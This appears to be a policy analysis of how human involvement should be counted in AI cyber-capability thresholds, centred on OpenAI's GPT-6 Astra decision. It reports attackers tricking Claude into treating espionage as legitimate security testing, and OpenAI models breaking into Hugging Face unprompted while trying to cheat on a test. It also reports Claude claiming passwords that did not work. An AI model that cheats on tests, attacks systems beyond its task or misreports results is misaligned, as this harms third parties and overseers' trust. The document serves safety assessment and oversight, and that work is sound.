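European data protection law has dealt with this problem for years. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. One example in its preamble is online recruitment "without any human intervention", which is almost the same wording as OpenAI's clause. A company might hope to escape the restriction by adding a person to the process, just as an AI developer might to stay below a threshold.

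European regulators rejected that tactic in their guidance. They still treat a decision as solely automated if an employee routinely applies a computer's output without influencing the result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. UK law now has a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026) dates the UK changes to 5 February 2026.

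The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, examined how employers use software that scores job applicants. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most employers thought their managers were making the decisions, but the evidence suggested that the decisions were solely automated. In one case study, a manager sees every applicant's answers and a red, amber or green score. The manager concentrates on the green applicants and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO counts those rejections as automated, even though the manager clicks the button.

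Successful applicants may receive proper consideration while others in the same process do not, so the ICO expects meaningful human involvement in the decision about each candidate. Averaging involvement across decisions would hide this difference. In a cyberattack test, a person might think hard about the harmless early commands, then approve the one that takes over the network without scrutiny. A reviewer should therefore assess the consequential steps separately.

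The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered human involvement at a later stage in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), often called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman's loan application after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the details as a trade secret and argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

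The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused loans to people with insufficient scores. The CJEU also saw a risk of circumvention, because if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the credit agency SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the lender generally couldn't.

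An AI assessor can apply the same reasoning by asking which step determines the outcome. If a model writes the attack plan and a person nearly always carries it out unchanged, the person's formal power to reject it shouldn't count for much. But frequent agreement doesn't prove that the person relies on the model. A loan officer who studies every file might reach the same answer as the score, and an expert might approve 99% of a model's proposals because 99% are good.

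Planted errors can show whether an approver is exercising judgement or is only nominally involved. A tester adds 20 plainly bad proposals to those awaiting approval, prevents them from taking effect, and counts how many the approver stops. An approver who stops 18 is exercising judgement, while one who stops only one is nominal, regardless of job title. The test works only if the approver doesn't know which proposals are planted or when to expect them.

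The word "meaningful" doesn't settle such disputes in advance, as the employers' mistake shows. California's AI law also uses it, so a developer there has a reason to argue that its monitoring is meaningful. Anthropic's staff, for instance, review about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that an automated system flags. The company could call this meaningful oversight because staff see the most worrying cases. A critic who borrowed the ICO's approach would reply that nobody looked at the rest. The ICO's criteria don't bind anyone in California, but both sides could use them to investigate whether a person could change the outcome before it took effect, and had the authority, discretion and competence to do so.

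### Making a model look as if it needs nobody

Autonomy helps sell products, and companies have exaggerated it before. In *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) describes a case it brought over Tesla's advertising of driver-assistance features as "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla's marketing described a system designed to make trips "with no action required by the person" in the driver's seat. The DMV gave the company 60 days to address its use of the word "autopilot" or face a 30-day suspension of its dealer licence.

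In an AI test, the easiest place to hide human work is the harness, because every counting rule allows people to build it. The ICO similarly says that helping to design recruitment software doesn't count as involvement in a decision, because the design work happens long before the decision and can't directly alter a specific outcome. That reasoning holds for a harness only if its builders didn't know the target. An engineer who knows that the target is a particular browser can add a tool that searches exactly where its flaws tend to be. Freezing the harness before anyone picks the target removes the problem. If it's too late for that, the tester can run the model again with a plain harness and publish both results.

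Choosing the target can also involve expert judgement. A specialist may know that one program has had little scrutiny, or may try several and keep the one where the model does well. Suppose a model beats two targets out of 20 and the developer describes only those two. Readers see two successes in two attempts, although the true success rate is 10%. An outsider can prevent this by drawing the targets at random from a list that the developer publishes beforehand.

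Discarding runs has the same effect on a single target. A model that succeeds 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in 20 runs (1 − 0.9^20), and the successful transcript will look just as impressive as one from a model that never fails. Reviewers can use computing bills as an independent check. If a developer reports five runs at about $429 each but the bill for the test is $8,580, enough for 20 runs, the reviewer should ask about the other 15. Some of the extra cost may come from legitimate practice runs, which the developer should have logged as practice.

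### Leaked answers and remembered flaws

Testers can help a model without realising it. In the protein-binding test that OpenAI retired, a variable name containing "single_true" revealed the number of correct answers.

The leak could have raised scores considerably. If credit requires the exact answer, a model that guesses yes or no for each of the five candidate proteins will be right about 3% of the time (0.5^5). A model that learns from the variable name that there is a single binder, and picks one at random, will be right 20% of the time. That is two-thirds of OpenAI's indicative threshold of 30%, and it requires no knowledge of biology. Astra scored 0%, so the leak evidently didn't help it.

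Nobody sent the model a message, so a run with this leak would still satisfy the strict counting rule, and a message log can't reveal the help. OpenAI found the leak by analysing transcripts of the model's work. To look for others, a tester could ask someone outside the team to search the file names, comments and variable names. The tester could then rename anything suspicious and repeat the test to see how much it had helped the model.

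Contamination lets a model draw on work by people who had no part in the test. In one ExploitBench task, OpenAI supplied a flaw catalogued in 2023, but Astra recalled and used a different one from 2024. Other people had found and published that second flaw, so the success is weak evidence that Astra can discover one itself. The ability would still be useful to a criminal, because many real computers run old software with published flaws. An assessor should record the result as exploiting a known flaw, which OpenAI's zero-day condition doesn't cover.

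The best check is to test a model on material it hasn't seen, but this requires a new set for each generation of models. The 20 flaws in OpenAI's replacement benchmark were new to Astra, but a later model may have read about all of them. Cutting off the internet, as the current version of ExploitGym does, stops a model from looking up a solution during the run but not from recalling one it saw in training.

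### What happened when carmakers counted interventions

Since 2014, California's regulations have required companies that test self-driving cars to report "disengagements", in which a safety driver takes control because of a technology failure or other concern. Companies largely decide for themselves what qualifies as an "other concern", and each developed its own way of counting interventions.

*The 2,578 Problems With Self-Driving Cars* (Harris, 2017) compared the disengagement reports for 2016. Bosch recorded more than 1,400 disengagements in 983 miles and Waymo recorded 124 in 635,868 miles, so Bosch's rate per mile was over 7,000 times Waymo's. But Waymo's drivers had taken the wheel many thousands of times. Waymo simulated what the car would have done without the driver, and reported only the cases in which it would have done something unsafe. If the drivers took the wheel 5,000 times,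 for example, a full count would have been about 40 times the published one.

Waymo had a reasonable argument for its method. A raw count of takeovers makes a company with cautious drivers look worse, and a takeover that prevented nothing reveals little about the car. But outsiders have to trust Waymo's simulator. They have to trust an AI developer in the same way if it leaves out interventions it considers unnecessary, so the developer should publish the raw count beside the filtered one.

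Companies also used their permits for different purposes. Tesla reported no disengagements for 2015, then 182 in 550 miles for 2016. Nearly all of them came from four cars over one long weekend, and Harris suggests that Tesla may have been filming a promotional video. A disengagement rate based on those miles is almost useless for judging Tesla's progress.

California's reports on autonomous vehicle testing left out driving on private roads, in other states and in simulation, as well as tests of systems below SAE Level 3. A company could therefore do its least reliable driving where it would not be reported. AI developers could do something similar if they were allowed to relabel a failed test as practice. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026) cautions that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across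 companies", although people had used them that way for years.

Claims Journal (2020) reports that Chris Urmson, chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora, also thought disengagement rates were a misguided benchmark of progress. An executive at Aurora's rival Cruise suggested reviewing large amounts of raw video instead, to learn why drivers had stepped in. These companies had an interest in avoiding unflattering numbers, but the California DMV eventually came to a similar view. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the agency removed disengagement reporting because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The new rules date from 28 April 2026, according to the California State Assembly (2026).

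Companies must now report takeovers only when the driver is responding to a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably, which still requires a judgement about the cause. The DMV's new measure of hard braking leaves less room for interpretation, so two companies with the same sensor data should get the same total. In the version the DMV proposed in February, an event counts if the car slows by at least 3 metres per second while braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, on a public road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more. The nearest equivalents in an AI test are events that a harness can record automatically, such as messages, restarts and approvals. A developer should publish those before saying which ones it thinks mattered.

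### From "human intervention" to "guiding each step"

OpenAI's decision on Astra raises the question of what happens when a developer paraphrases its own threshold. OpenAI summarised the exploit condition in its announcement of 1 September and used almost the same wording two days later in its *Safety overview* (2026).

| Preparedness Framework | Announcement | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| "tool-augmented model" | "with the right tools and access" | Adds access |
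| "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" | "previously unknown security flaws" and ways to exploit them | Drops the severity levels |
| "many hardened real-world critical systems" | "many well-protected systems" | Drops "real-world" and "critical" |
| "without human intervention" | "without a person guiding each step" | Could allow some guidance |

The last change matters most here because an attack in which an expert guided 10 of 50 steps would fit the announcement's wording but not the framework's.

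The new phrase is arguably a fair paraphrase for people who have never seen the framework, since most of them would take it to mean that nobody steers the model. OpenAI also states both Critical conditions further down in the announcement, including the words "without human intervention". Its expert-led test was stricter than the paraphrase because it barred the experts from giving any guidance. A looser test would also have made it easier to place Astra in the tier with the heaviest safeguards, which a company trying to avoid those safeguards would not want.

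OpenAI may instead have applied a looser test and described it accurately. The company used the phrase in at least three documents, so it was hardly a mistake. Its description of "minimal human interaction" in the expert-led test is similarly loose. Claiming that a model needs little guidance also helps promote it two days before a release.

The first reading is more likely, mainly because OpenAI quoted the original words in the same announcement and banned guidance in its test. The greater danger is that OpenAI could later return to the literal words and point to a single restart to keep a future model below Critical. Astra and its successor would then have faced different tests under the same clause, and nobody could compare the results. A reviewer should therefore take the threshold from the framework itself, ask the developer which counting rule it used, and ask whether it would apply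 the same rule to the next model.

### A reviewer's checklist

1. Ask for the rules that the tester fixed in advance. A dated plan should contain the counting rule, the targets or the method of choosing them, the budget, and the treatment of interrupted runs. Any later change needs a date and a reason.
2. Ask for full logs. They should cover messages, approvals, refusals and restarts, along with every file the model could read and every change to the harness. If security prevents publication, an outsider should see them in private.
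3. Check that the developer reports all runs, including practice runs and failures. The run numbers should have no gaps, and the total should fit the computing bill.
4. Look for the human minutes, separated into work before, during and after the run, with the skill each part required. A 12-hour run without a single message means something different if specialists spent 300 hours preparing for that target.
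5. Find out whether an outside rater scored the runs. The rater should classify the human acts without knowing which runs succeeded, choose some of the targets, and be free to publish disagreements. If the developer can redact the rater's evidence, as Anthropic did with METR's, the rater should say which conclusions depend on the missing parts.

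## Does the absence of a human track the added risk

To judge how much harm a model adds, an assessor needs to know more than what it can do without human help. A model that fails a test on its own may still make a skilled criminal far more successful. It may also pass by doing only what criminals could already do.

### A comparison with four groups

To find out, a tester would give the same task to novices and experts without AI, novices and experts with AI, and AI alone. Each group needs the same targets, time limit and definition of success. The tester could then compare novices with AI to novices without it, and experts with AI to experts without it.

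If AI alone does as well as experts with AI, the experts add nothing to that task. If AI alone does worse than novices with AI, even an unskilled person adds something the model lacks. A human-absence clause uses only the result for AI alone.

The full comparison is expensive, mainly because of the people it requires. A tester needs about 23 experts with AI and 23 without to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in experts' success rate from 20% to 60%. Tests on live systems also need someone who can stop them. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes an experiment at a university in which a member of the research team watched every session and could end it by stopping the agent, shutting down its machine or cutting the connection.

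### Adding up the marginal risk

An assessor can turn such results into an estimate of marginal risk by adding up the harm from each kind of actor:

Added harm = Σ (number of actors × attempts per actor × change in success rate × harm per success)

The Σ means that the assessor multiplies the factors separately for novices, criminal gangs, state hackers and so on, then adds the results. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modeled nine kinds of cyberattack using the same four factors. They estimated that the AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm in seven of the nine. No single factor accounted for most of the increase across the nine models.

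The short formula assumes that AI changes only the success rate. AI may also attract new attackers, let each one try more often, and put higher-value victims within reach. A fuller calculation multiplies all four factors with AI and subtracts their product without it. If AI raised every factor by half, expected harm would be about five times as high (1.5⁴ ≈ 5.1), but someone who measured only the success rate would see a rise of 50%.

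The clause can rank two models wrongly. In an invented example, Model X can't complete a certain attack alone, but it raises the success rate of 50 experts from 20% to 60%. If each expert tries once, X adds 20 successes (50 × 0.4). Model Y completes the attack alone in 1% of runs. If 1,000 novices who could do nothing without it each start one run, Y adds 10 successes. The clause would rank Y as the greater risk because only Y can complete the attack without a human, but X adds twice as many successes.

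The order changes if novices can try repeatedly. If each novice runs Y ten times, about 96 succeed at least once (1,000 × (1 − 0.99¹⁰)). The next table shows how the comparison depends on who can repeat the attack and what the assessor counts.

| Attempts | What the assessor counts | X adds | Y adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One each | People who succeed | 20 | 10 |
| One per expert, ten per novice | People who succeed at least once | 20 | 96 |
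| Ten each | People who succeed at least once | 5 | 96 |
| Ten each | Successful attacks | 200 | 100 |

With ten attempts each, 89% of the experts would succeed at least once without X, so X adds only about five people to the total. Counting the people who succeed at least once suits an attack that does its damage once, such as stealing a particular secret. For ransom attacks, where every success has a new victim, the assessor should count successful attacks, and by that measure X is again the more harmful model.

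The clause is therefore misleading when attempts are few. It works best when an attempt takes a novice only some computing time but takes an expert days of work. Even then, it relies on the assumptions that all successes do similar damage and that repeated attempts have independent chances of success. If an expert's success does ten times as much damage as a novice's, X's 20 successes do more damage than Y's 96. And if Y succeeds 1% of the time because one target in a hundred has a flaw it can find, running it ten times against the same target achieves no more than running it once.

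An assessor who ran only a short test would probably put Y below the threshold along with X. In 12 unaided runs, Y would have only an 11% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹²).

The number of attempts is also hard to estimate. When Murray and colleagues asked nine security experts for figures, the experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage they would do, than about probabilities of success. Testing a model more carefully can't settle those disagreements, because they concern how criminals will behave.

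### People with AI against AI alone

Two studies by the research organisation RAND come close to a full comparison. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave 157 novices and more technical people three simulated attacks to carry out from start to finish. Half of them could use AI models from 2025. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Almost nobody completed the harder ones, with or without AI, and most of the differences could have been due to chance.

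In April 2026, RAND tried the same challenges with newer models and hardly any human help. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) report in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Anthropic's Claude Code solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful security knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only to work around frozen programs. Those runs would fail the strict counting rule but meet the no-expertise rule.

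The two studies used different AI systems, so they don't show that the people in the first study held the AI back. Those participants used chatbots, which refused requests from half of them, while the later test used newer models that could act on their own. RAND would need to test a group of novices using Claude Code to separate the effect of removing the person from the effect of improving the AI.

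The second study partly supports the clause, because once a model can complete an attack from a simple prompt, anyone who can install it and get past its safeguards can do the same. Success without human help therefore gives a rough minimum for how much the model could help a novice. A model that fails on its own could still be of great help, though, because a person might supply exactly what it is missing.

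That seems to have happened in a more recent experiment. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people eight hours each to find and exploit weaknesses in identical test networks. The researchers paired participants by experience, then randomly chose one from each pair to use Claude Code with a Chinese model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. They also did one run with the same AI working alone. The score in the table gives more points for more serious findings.

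| Measure | 20 people without AI | 20 people with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 26.75 on average | 65.95 on average | 76 |
| Findings | 5.6 on average | 15.3 on average | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 people | 13 people | No |
| Acted outside the permitted targets | 2 people | 15 people | Yes |

AI alone beat the average person with AI on score and number of findings, but it never got past the outer part of the network. An assessor would therefore conclude that people were unnecessary if they used the score, but essential if they used access to the internal systems, which a real attacker would usually care about more. However, one failed run is weak evidence, since the true success rate could still be as high as 95%. The researchers also chose a model that rarely refused security work, so we can't infer much from the result about stronger models such as GPT-6 Astra.

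The people using AI did much more than approve its proposals. Yu and colleagues counted 1,131 interventions, about 57 per person, and in nearly half of them the person told the AI what to do next. Someone working without AI got the highest individual score, 158. People without AI also made 16 findings that nobody with AI made, including one in the most serious category. The researchers didn't report results for novices and experts separately, so the averages may hide a large difference between them.

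A little human help can matter as much as constant direction. In *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026) ran several AI agents on the 17 challenges of a student hacking contest. The best agent scored 4,900 points on its own, enough for second place, for about $96. Its developers then worked with it on the five challenges it had failed and solved two of them, raising the score to 5,700, which would have won the contest.

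In one of those challenges, the agent had used up its budget trying to open a graphical program on a machine without a screen. A person with relevant experience told it to examine the code instead, supplied a file that a firewall had blocked, and suggested that it look more widely. Supplying the file was routine, but the other two steps required judgement. The developers knew which challenges the agent had failed, so the comparison with the student teams isn't entirely fair.

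People can also make an AI less effective. Most of the student teams scored below the best agent even though they had an AI assistant, and Tang and colleagues attribute much of this to poor prompts and missing context. A novice who directs a model may therefore do worse than the same model working alone.

Skilled people seem to gain proportionally less from AI, although they start from a higher level. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* describes a 72-hour contest between 120 teams using AI agents and 958 teams without them. The AI teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the others overall, but only 1.69 times the rate among the top 5%. The best team without AI beat the best team with it. Teams weren't randomly assigned to the two groups, so those with AI may have differed in other ways.

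That contest took place in 2025, and the best teams have since improved. Hack The Box's *The AI Accelerated Cyber Team* reports that 15 teams completed every challenge in one of the organiser's 2026 contests, up from three the year before. The number and mix of challenges also changed, so AI may not explain the increase.

A smaller proportional increase in success rate can add more harm. If AI triples a novice's success rate from 2% to 6%, it adds 4 percentage points. Raising an expert's rate from 40% to 60% increases it by only half but adds 20 points. An assessor needs the difference in percentage points because the marginal-risk formula multiplies it by the number of attempts.

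Ordinary coding gives some idea of why experts remain useful. In its study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that each prompt from an expert led to about 12 actions by Claude, and each prompt from a novice to five. The gap appeared within every kind of work. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the month, the user's occupation and the model family, it estimated that the number of actions rose 9% with each step on its five-point expertise scale, or about 41% from novice to expert (1.09⁴).

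Expertise mattered most when something went wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with experts reached verified success, compared with 4% of those with novices. Anthropic didn't study attacks, but attacks on well-defended systems often run into trouble, so expertise might matter there too. The amount of human work a model needs depends partly on the user, so an assessor who measures it only with novices may underestimate what an expert could do with the model.

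### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to spy on technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a handful.

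Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets, built the harness, and tricked Claude into believing it was helping with legitimate security tests. According to Anthropic, they then made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to move from scouting a network to attacking it and which stolen data to keep.

If people did a share *h* of the work, the same staff could run at most 1/*h* times as many operations as before. At 10% to 20%, the group could have run up to five to ten times as many. Anthropic also gives an example in which Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings. The review took 3% to 4% of their combined time, which would allow up to 25 to 31 times as many operations, but the example leaves out choosing targets and building the harness.

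Both results are upper limits. IAPS's *The Emergence of Autonomous Cyber Attacks* points out that some stages of an attack delay the whole campaign more than others, and speeding up the other stages doesn't remove those delays. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so people had to check its results.

The 80% to 90% figure is also uncertain. Anthropic inferred it from the speed, number and pattern of requests to Claude, and couldn't see what the hackers did elsewhere. If they spent many hours testing stolen passwords by hand, the human share was higher than Anthropic thought. At a human share of 40%, the formula would allow only 2.5 times as many operations.

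Anthropic called the campaign a cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention at scale", but people did intervene at several points, so a literal human-absence clause wouldn't cover it. The campaign doesn't fit the supervised rule either, because people decided which data to take, which is more than simple approval. A model could evidently help break into major organisations before it met the human-absence clause.

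Outside researchers doubted that the campaign was as important as Anthropic suggested. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) raises three main objections: few attacks succeeded, the hackers relied on familiar tools that defenders can already detect, and security professionals weren't getting comparable results from the same models. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group refused to believe that attackers could make the models do things "that nobody else can".

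Tentler's objection has weakened, since RAND's researchers needed only simple prompts a few months later. The low success rate is also less reassuring than it looks, because an attacker who can run ten times as many operations needs only a tenth of the previous success rate to break into the same number of organisations. Suppose one team attacks three targets with a 50% success rate and another attacks 30 with a 10% success rate. The first team expects 1.5 successes and the second expects three.

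The critics have a stronger argument when they ask what the hackers would have achieved without AI. A state-sponsored group can hire people, and its own specialists might have broken into as many organisations by more traditional means. Anthropic provides no baseline for comparison, so the campaign shows that AI can do most of the work in a real attack, but not how much harm the AI added.

### Attacks in 2026

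Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) adds cases from operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. These cases can't show how much an average criminal gains from AI, because Anthropic, as quoted by WDBO, says they "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it had found. CyberScoop concludes from the report that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals, which goes further than the cases can support.

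A broader sample consists of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic concluded that low-risk and high-risk users now differed mainly in how they organised the AI's work (orchestration) rather than in technical skill. It expects the harness that attackers build to become the best sign of how dangerous they are. The sample includes only users Anthropic caught, and the most skilled may have avoided detection.

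If Anthropic is right, the clause leaves out the most important human contribution, because every counting rule allows people to build the harness before the run. This omission matters less if attackers share their harnesses. Once a skilled group has published one, thousands of people who couldn't have built it can use it, and an unaided test with that harness gives a fair idea of what they could do.

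CyberScoop reported in November 2026 that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency described the attacks as faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. In the marginal-risk formula, this suggests a large increase in the number of attempts, mostly against poorly defended targets.

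Attacks like these fall outside OpenAI's Critical tier, whoever carries them out, because both of its cyber conditions require hardened targets. That may be reasonable, since OpenAI wrote the tier for catastrophes and many small thefts may never add up to one. But a model rated below Critical could still add substantially to ordinary crime.

Partial automation can also be dangerous in more serious attacks. Booz Allen, a consultancy, tested 18 models and found only one that could carry out every stage of an attack. It argues that being able to do so "is not the threshold for danger", because many of the others can already find flaws, write exploits and gain access. A person who can do the remaining stages may find one of those models almost as useful as the one that can do everything. Similarly, AI research at Anthropic sped up while people still took part in all of it.

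### Harm that nobody directed

The marginal-risk formula begins with the number of actors, but a model can cause harm that no person intended. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the agent took tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

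OpenAI later found that its own models were responsible. It had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on hacking tasks, with their usual refusals reduced. According to Epoch AI, the models attacked Hugging Face on their own while trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's staff had started the test and supplied the environment, but nobody had chosen Hugging Face as a target.

For harm of this kind, an assessor has to replace the number of attackers with the number of times the model runs, and add the chance that it attempts something harmful:

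Added harm = runs × chance of a harmful attempt × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose a developer runs a model 100,000 times a year, the model attempts an unauthorised attack in one of every 10,000 runs, and 20% of those attempts succeed. That would be two break-ins a year. Neither would happen without the model, so both count as marginal risk.

The clause tracks this danger much better than it tracks misuse. No human is there to supply the skills a model lacks, so model X, which depends on experts, would be unlikely to succeed. Model Y could do damage on its own, and a developer that runs it often enough should expect it to succeed eventually.

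Unaided ability still covers only one of the four factors. Based on tests it ran after the incident, OpenAI believes the safeguards on its released products would have prevented it. If so, the same models posed different risks depending on their safeguards. The incident also happened before OpenAI had placed any model at Critical, so a developer can't assume that models below that tier won't attack anyone without being asked.

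### How accurate the clause needs to be

A defender of the clause can reply that it only needs to be roughly right. Speed limits are useful because they are easy to check and faster driving is usually more dangerous, even though they don't measure the danger of each journey. Koessler et al. and the Frontier Model Forum make a similar case for capability thresholds in general. They consider capabilities a better guide to risk than the computing power used in training, and easier to evaluate than risk itself.

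Murray and colleagues call capability "an imperfect proxy" for risk, and argue that a company that doesn't measure risk can't tell how far its safeguards reduce it. But they advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers from their own risk models. For one type of ransom attack, their human experts' estimates of the added risk were sometimes more than ten times those from simulated experts. A developer that abandoned capability thresholds now would have little to replace them with.

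The clause probably works well for ranking successive generations of models, because a model that can do more alone can usually do more for its users too. It is less reliable for deciding whether a particular model is dangerous enough to need protection, since that model may lack one skill that many attackers have. Yu and colleagues' AI, which got no further than the outer network when working alone, might be an example.

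The two possible mistakes also harm different people. If the clause puts a model like Y in the top tier when few people would ever use it to attack anyone, the developer pays for safeguards it didn't need. If the clause leaves out a model like X, the harm falls on the people attacked with it. A developer can tolerate the second kind of mistake only if something else catches it.

Lower tiers based on uplift could include model X, depending on whose uplift they count. Google DeepMind's cyber level is based on added harm and doesn't depend on the attacker's skill, so it could include X. Amazon's threshold, as the Frontier Model Forum reproduces it, concerns help for a "moderately skilled actor", such as someone with an undergraduate's understanding of hacking, so it could exclude X, which helps experts. OpenAI's High cyber tier would include X only if assisting people is enough to qualify.

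If a lower tier does include X, leaving it out of the top tier may have limited consequences. OpenAI's High safeguards already cover a model's release, and outsiders can't normally use the model before then. The Critical tier adds protections during development, when the main dangers are that someone steals the model or that it acts without orders. X is unlikely to do much damage without orders, so it needs those protections mainly against theft.

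Theft is a serious exception, because the people most able to steal a model are often those who would gain most from X. A state-sponsored group has both the skill to break into a developer's systems and the experts to use a stolen model, so X's need for an expert's help would hardly be an obstacle.

Lower tiers also depend on uplift trials, which are slow and quickly go out of date. The novice biology trial used models from mid-2025, and newer models had solved the hardest challenges in RAND's first cyber study before the study's results came out. Tests of AI alone take hours or days, so a developer can repeat them for every new model.

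An assessor who can't run all four groups should supplement the unaided test with a test of experts, half with AI and half without. The unaided result gives a rough minimum for what a novice could achieve, but it shows very little of what the model could do for someone who knows how to correct its mistakes.

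## Writing the decision and choosing a better threshold

After the tests, someone has to assign a tier based on mixed evidence. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, decides. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse a decision.

The group has little power of its own. According to OpenAI, leadership appoints its members for one-year terms, can reappoint them, and can make decisions without the group. This prevents the group from blocking an urgent decision, but it also means that the people responsible for selling a model choose who advises on whether it is too dangerous. The staff behind the recommendations may also have changed. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July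 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

### "Cannot rule out" and the cost of each error

The framework requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach" Critical. A "cannot rule out" decision, which is not among the findings the framework lists for the group, applies that idea to an existing model. The company treats the model as dangerous for some purposes while testing continues.

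If a company wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, it may train and release the model without the protections it needs. Wrongly deciding that the model is above the threshold delays a product, makes the company pay for unnecessary safeguards and keeps a useful tool from defenders. Let *D* be the loss from this second error, and *H* the harm that the safeguards would have prevented if the model really was above the threshold. Treating the model as above has the lower expected loss whenever the probability that it is above exceeds *D*/(*D* + *H*).

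If a false alarm costs $200 million and a miss costs $10 billion, the cutoff is about a 2% probability that the model is above the threshold. A company that is 95% sure its model is below the threshold should still act as if it were above, because the expected cost of a miss (5% of $10 billion, or $500 million) is larger than that of a false alarm (95% of $200 million, or $190 million). If the two errors cost the same, the cutoff is 50%. Waiting until the company is nearly certain the model is above the threshold makes sense only if a false alarm costs far more than a miss.

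A "cannot rule out" decision makes a false alarm less disruptive, because the company can stop its riskiest work and continue the rest. But a company could also stay in that position indefinitely to avoid the full duties of the top tier. The company should therefore state in its decision which work will stop, which tests will settle the matter, and the date by which it will decide.

### How OpenAI decided on GPT-6 Astra

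Some critics thought OpenAI had reached the Critical threshold before it said anything about Astra. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, quotes several of them on the July Hugging Face break-in. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, thought a plain reading of the threshold covered the models involved, but conceded that the phrase "all severity levels" was open to dispute. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about whether the models met the threshold.

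Johnson's case is stronger under the campaign condition, which mentions neither severity levels nor "many" systems. The models devised an attack that nobody had asked for. But the condition requires a hardened target, so whether the break-in met it depends on how well defended Hugging Face was. GPT-5.6 Sol later failed every run on the Zero Energy range, which supports OpenAI's High rating for that model, but a more capable unreleased model also took part in the break-in.

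On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused internal work on the model that didn't yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring Astra wherever it worked as an agent. It also told the White House that it planned to delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

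On 18 August, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, but other work had resumed case by case. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. If staff could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they had to pause the work.

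The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI rated Astra Critical and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but at first limited its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It planned to extend them to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue access programme.

### Whether OpenAI halted development

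| What the 2025 framework set out | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Halt further development at Critical until OpenAI has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused or delayed parts of the work and continued the parts that met stricter controls |
| Put extra safeguards in place during development | Added isolation, encryption and monitoring |
| Sufficiently minimise the risk before release | Judged that it had done so, and restricted advanced cyber use |
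| Expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Rated Astra Critical under the 2025 version |

OpenAI probably complied with the wording of its halt rule. The rule applies once a model has reached Critical, and OpenAI didn't make that finding until September. The halt also lasts only until the company has "specified" adequate safeguards, which is easier than building them. By 18 August OpenAI had defined stronger requirements and started to implement them. A more cautious reader might argue that the rule applied from 7 August, in which case any continued development between 7 and 18 August is harder to defend.

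However, the rule as written requires little. The framework describes safeguards for High in an appendix but includes no published standard for Critical, so OpenAI wrote one during the pause and then judged its own compliance. Outsiders can confirm that OpenAI slowed down but can't check whether it did so enough.

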